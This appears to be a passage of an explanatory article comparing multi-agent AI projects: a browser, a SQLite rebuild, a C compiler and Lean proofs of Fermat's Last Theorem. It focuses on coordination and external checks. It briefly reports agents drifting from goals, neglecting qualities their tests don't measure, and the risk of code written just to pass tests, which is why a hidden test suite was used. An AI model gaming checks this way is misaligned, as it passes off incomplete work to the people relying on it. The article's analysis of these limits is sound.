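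Giving agents separate roles solved most of these problems. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Workers (executors) each completed one task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle began with fresh agents. The developers also tried an integrator to check quality and resolve conflicts between changes, but removed it because it delayed workers who could resolve conflicts themselves.

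With this design, agents spent nearly a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. The browser's quality is harder to judge. The January account doesn't mention an external check of it. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as writing that it "kind of works". Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, adds that the browser was never meant for outside use and that the developers expected imperfections. In another project, agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one web framework to another. That work passed early automated tests but still needed careful human review.

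Lin reports that model choice mattered in such long runs, and prompt wording mattered more. GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, a model trained specifically for coding. The system still needed regular fresh starts because agents drifted from their goals, and some ran for far too long.

### A test the agents never saw

Cursor later compared this system with a new one on a task that was easier to grade. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* (2026) describes how both systems rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without source code or internet access. Cursor graded the results on millions of database queries with known answers. The agents didn't know this test suite existed, so they couldn't write code just to pass it.

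After four hours, versions of the new system passed 73–85% of the tests, and versions of the old system passed 11–77%. Every version of the new system later reached 100%.

The old system spent much of its effort on conflicts. In one pair of runs with Grok 4.5, it had over 70,000 conflicts between changes within two hours, while the new system stayed below 1,000. Different planners in the old system also unknowingly built the same component, and its program contained three packages for the same database language.

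The new system's agents recorded design decisions in shared documents, and the compiler checked the code's links to those documents. A neutral agent settled conflicts. Agents could also change code outside their own area, even if this broke something, because the compiler would show what else needed changing.

Cursor tried three kinds of reviewer. One saw everything a worker had done, another saw only the worker's output, and a third saw only the resulting code. None caught every fault, but together they were more reliable. This supports giving critics different evidence instead of just adding more critics.

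Most of the savings came from cheaper workers. The project cost $5,153 with Claude Opus 4.8 in both roles, but $1,339 with Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as the workers. With Fable 5 it cost $20,057 in both roles and $2,234 as planner with Composer 2.5 workers. This seems to support the common advice to use an expensive model for planning, although Kim and colleagues found the opposite for web research. But Composer 2.5 scores about as well as much more expensive models on coding benchmarks, so these workers were cheap but still capable. There was also no test of a single agent with the same budget.

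### A C compiler without an orchestrator

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler over two weeks. They produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000.

No agent planned for the others. A simple program restarted each agent whenever it finished a task, and the agent then usually chose the next most obvious problem. To claim a task, an agent added a file named after the task to the shared project. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version control software forced the second to choose a different one.

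These locks worked for 16 agents, while Cursor's had failed for 20, possibly because an agent that lost a claim could go straight to another task, while Cursor's agents had to wait for access to one shared file. The compiler project also had hundreds of independent tests. Agents could see from a failing test what needed fixing, so they were less likely to make pointless small changes.

The agents got stuck when they tried to compile Linux, because its central program, the kernel, worked either as a whole or not at all. As a result, they all kept fixing the same bug. Carlini solved this with the established compiler GCC:

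1. Compile a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler.
2. Run the kernel. If it works, the new compiler has handled its share correctly.
3. If it fails, compile some of that share with GCC as well, and repeat until the faulty files are clear.

The agents could now look for bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents later had to search for those pairs too.

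Carlini worked mostly on the tests and on making their results easy for agents to use. The tests printed only a few lines and saved the rest to a file, to avoid filling the context window. Agents also tended to spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always ran the same sample, so it could notice when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents and together covered all the files.

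The compiler could build a working version of Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. The code it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. It relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. Carlini tried hard to remove the remaining faults, but new features and repairs often broke existing features. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that Chris Lattner, a compiler expert, compared the result to a competent textbook implementation.

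### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic published the result in September.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab that links mathematical statements in a dependency graph (DAPLab, 2026). An agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and any agent could check which of them still needed a proof. Each statement and each proof had its own file, so agents didn't overwrite one another's work. The platform also included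 a description of every statement in ordinary language, which helped agents find results they could reuse.

Agents can't use Lean to find out whether an unproved statement is worth attempting, and they could spend days trying to prove a false one. Other agents therefore usually checked each statement before anyone tried to prove it, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* (2026). These reviews were fallible. On the last day, one reviewer accepted a false statement on the basis of a general argument, but before anyone had started on a proof, another agent found a counterexample by calculating a particular case.

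People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing a particular part soon. They wrote none of the mathematics. The agents often greatly overestimated how long their work would take. On the fifth day, they planned one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem, and they finished it that evening.

Prove2Me marked the final theorem as proved, but the work still needed another check because the platform had compiled each proof separately and assumed the statements each one relied on were true. An agent told the project's readers that the theorem was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Anthropic's team then recompiled all 29,511 theorems, built them as a single project and ran two outside checking tools. One of the tools confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement rather than an easier one.

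The proof is correct but badly organised. Claude later counted that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files matched a statement in another file word for word, and that one basic result appeared in over 300 files. Moving to a newer version of Lean and its library required changes to 26% of the proof files. Dividing the work into separate files let agents work in parallel, but it also let them prove the same results repeatedly.

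### The same theorem with 1,000 agents

In November 2026, Zhang, Peng and colleagues reported a second run, this time without Prove2Me or a researcher steering the work. One lead agent divided the task among 999 helpers, which used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. The helpers submitted each proof to a shared project, where a grader checked it. The run took 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first, and its proof was a seventh as long.

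The comparison doesn't show that 1,000 agents are more efficient than dozens, because the second team used a newer model, an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, and had a considerable head start. The researchers gave it a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions used in them, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 results from the first run. People had supplied the top level of the plan, but the agents had to work out everything beneath it.

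The main obstacle in preparing for this run was a lack of computing resources. When agents shared one machine, more than half of the 100-agent trials had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The researchers then gave each agent its own virtual machine. During the run, the harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to continue.

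### What the external checks contributed

| Project | Who planned | What checked the work | Known faults in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker | A planner, from one sentence | A critic using the running program | Untested features, awkward controls |
| Browser | Several levels of planners | A judge after each cycle | Unspecified imperfections |
| SQLite copy | Several levels of planners | Agent reviewers, and a hidden test suite for grading | None in the tested queries |
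| C compiler | Each agent for itself | Test suites and comparison with GCC | Slow output, one missing stage |
| Fermat, first run | The agents, through a shared graph | Lean, with agents reviewing statements | Heavy duplication |
| Fermat, second run | A lead agent, from supplied milestones | Lean | Not reported |

The evidence of success is strongest for projects with external checks. Anyone can run the published files of the Fermat proof through Lean, so we can be confident that the proof is right without trusting the agents or Anthropic's description of them. For the game maker, we have to rely on the judgement of the person who built it.

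An external check also helps agents coordinate. A list of failing tests or unproved statements shows everyone what remains to be done, so agents depend less on one another's reports. But the check has to assess each piece of work separately. Checking whether Linux starts is a reliable test, yet it left 16 agents working on the same bug until Carlini used GCC to divide up the work. Lean can check each theorem separately, which is part of why so many agents could work on one proof.

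Agents also neglect whatever the check doesn't measure. The compiler's tests covered whether programs worked more than how fast they ran, and Lean accepts a proof no matter how repetitive it is. Carlini warns that people can easily mistake passing tests for finished work. A critic is still useful for qualities the tests leave out. For example, one of Carlini's agents had the job of criticising the compiler's design and improving its structure.

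None of these projects tested the same system with and without its external check, so it is reasonable to infer that the checks were important, but their effect wasn't measured. The checks were also unusually good because the agents were mostly reproducing something that already existed. GCC, SQLite's known answers and Wiles's proof all served as references. A new product has none, so its developers or their agents have to write down what they want in terms a critic can test, as the game maker's agents did before each sprint.
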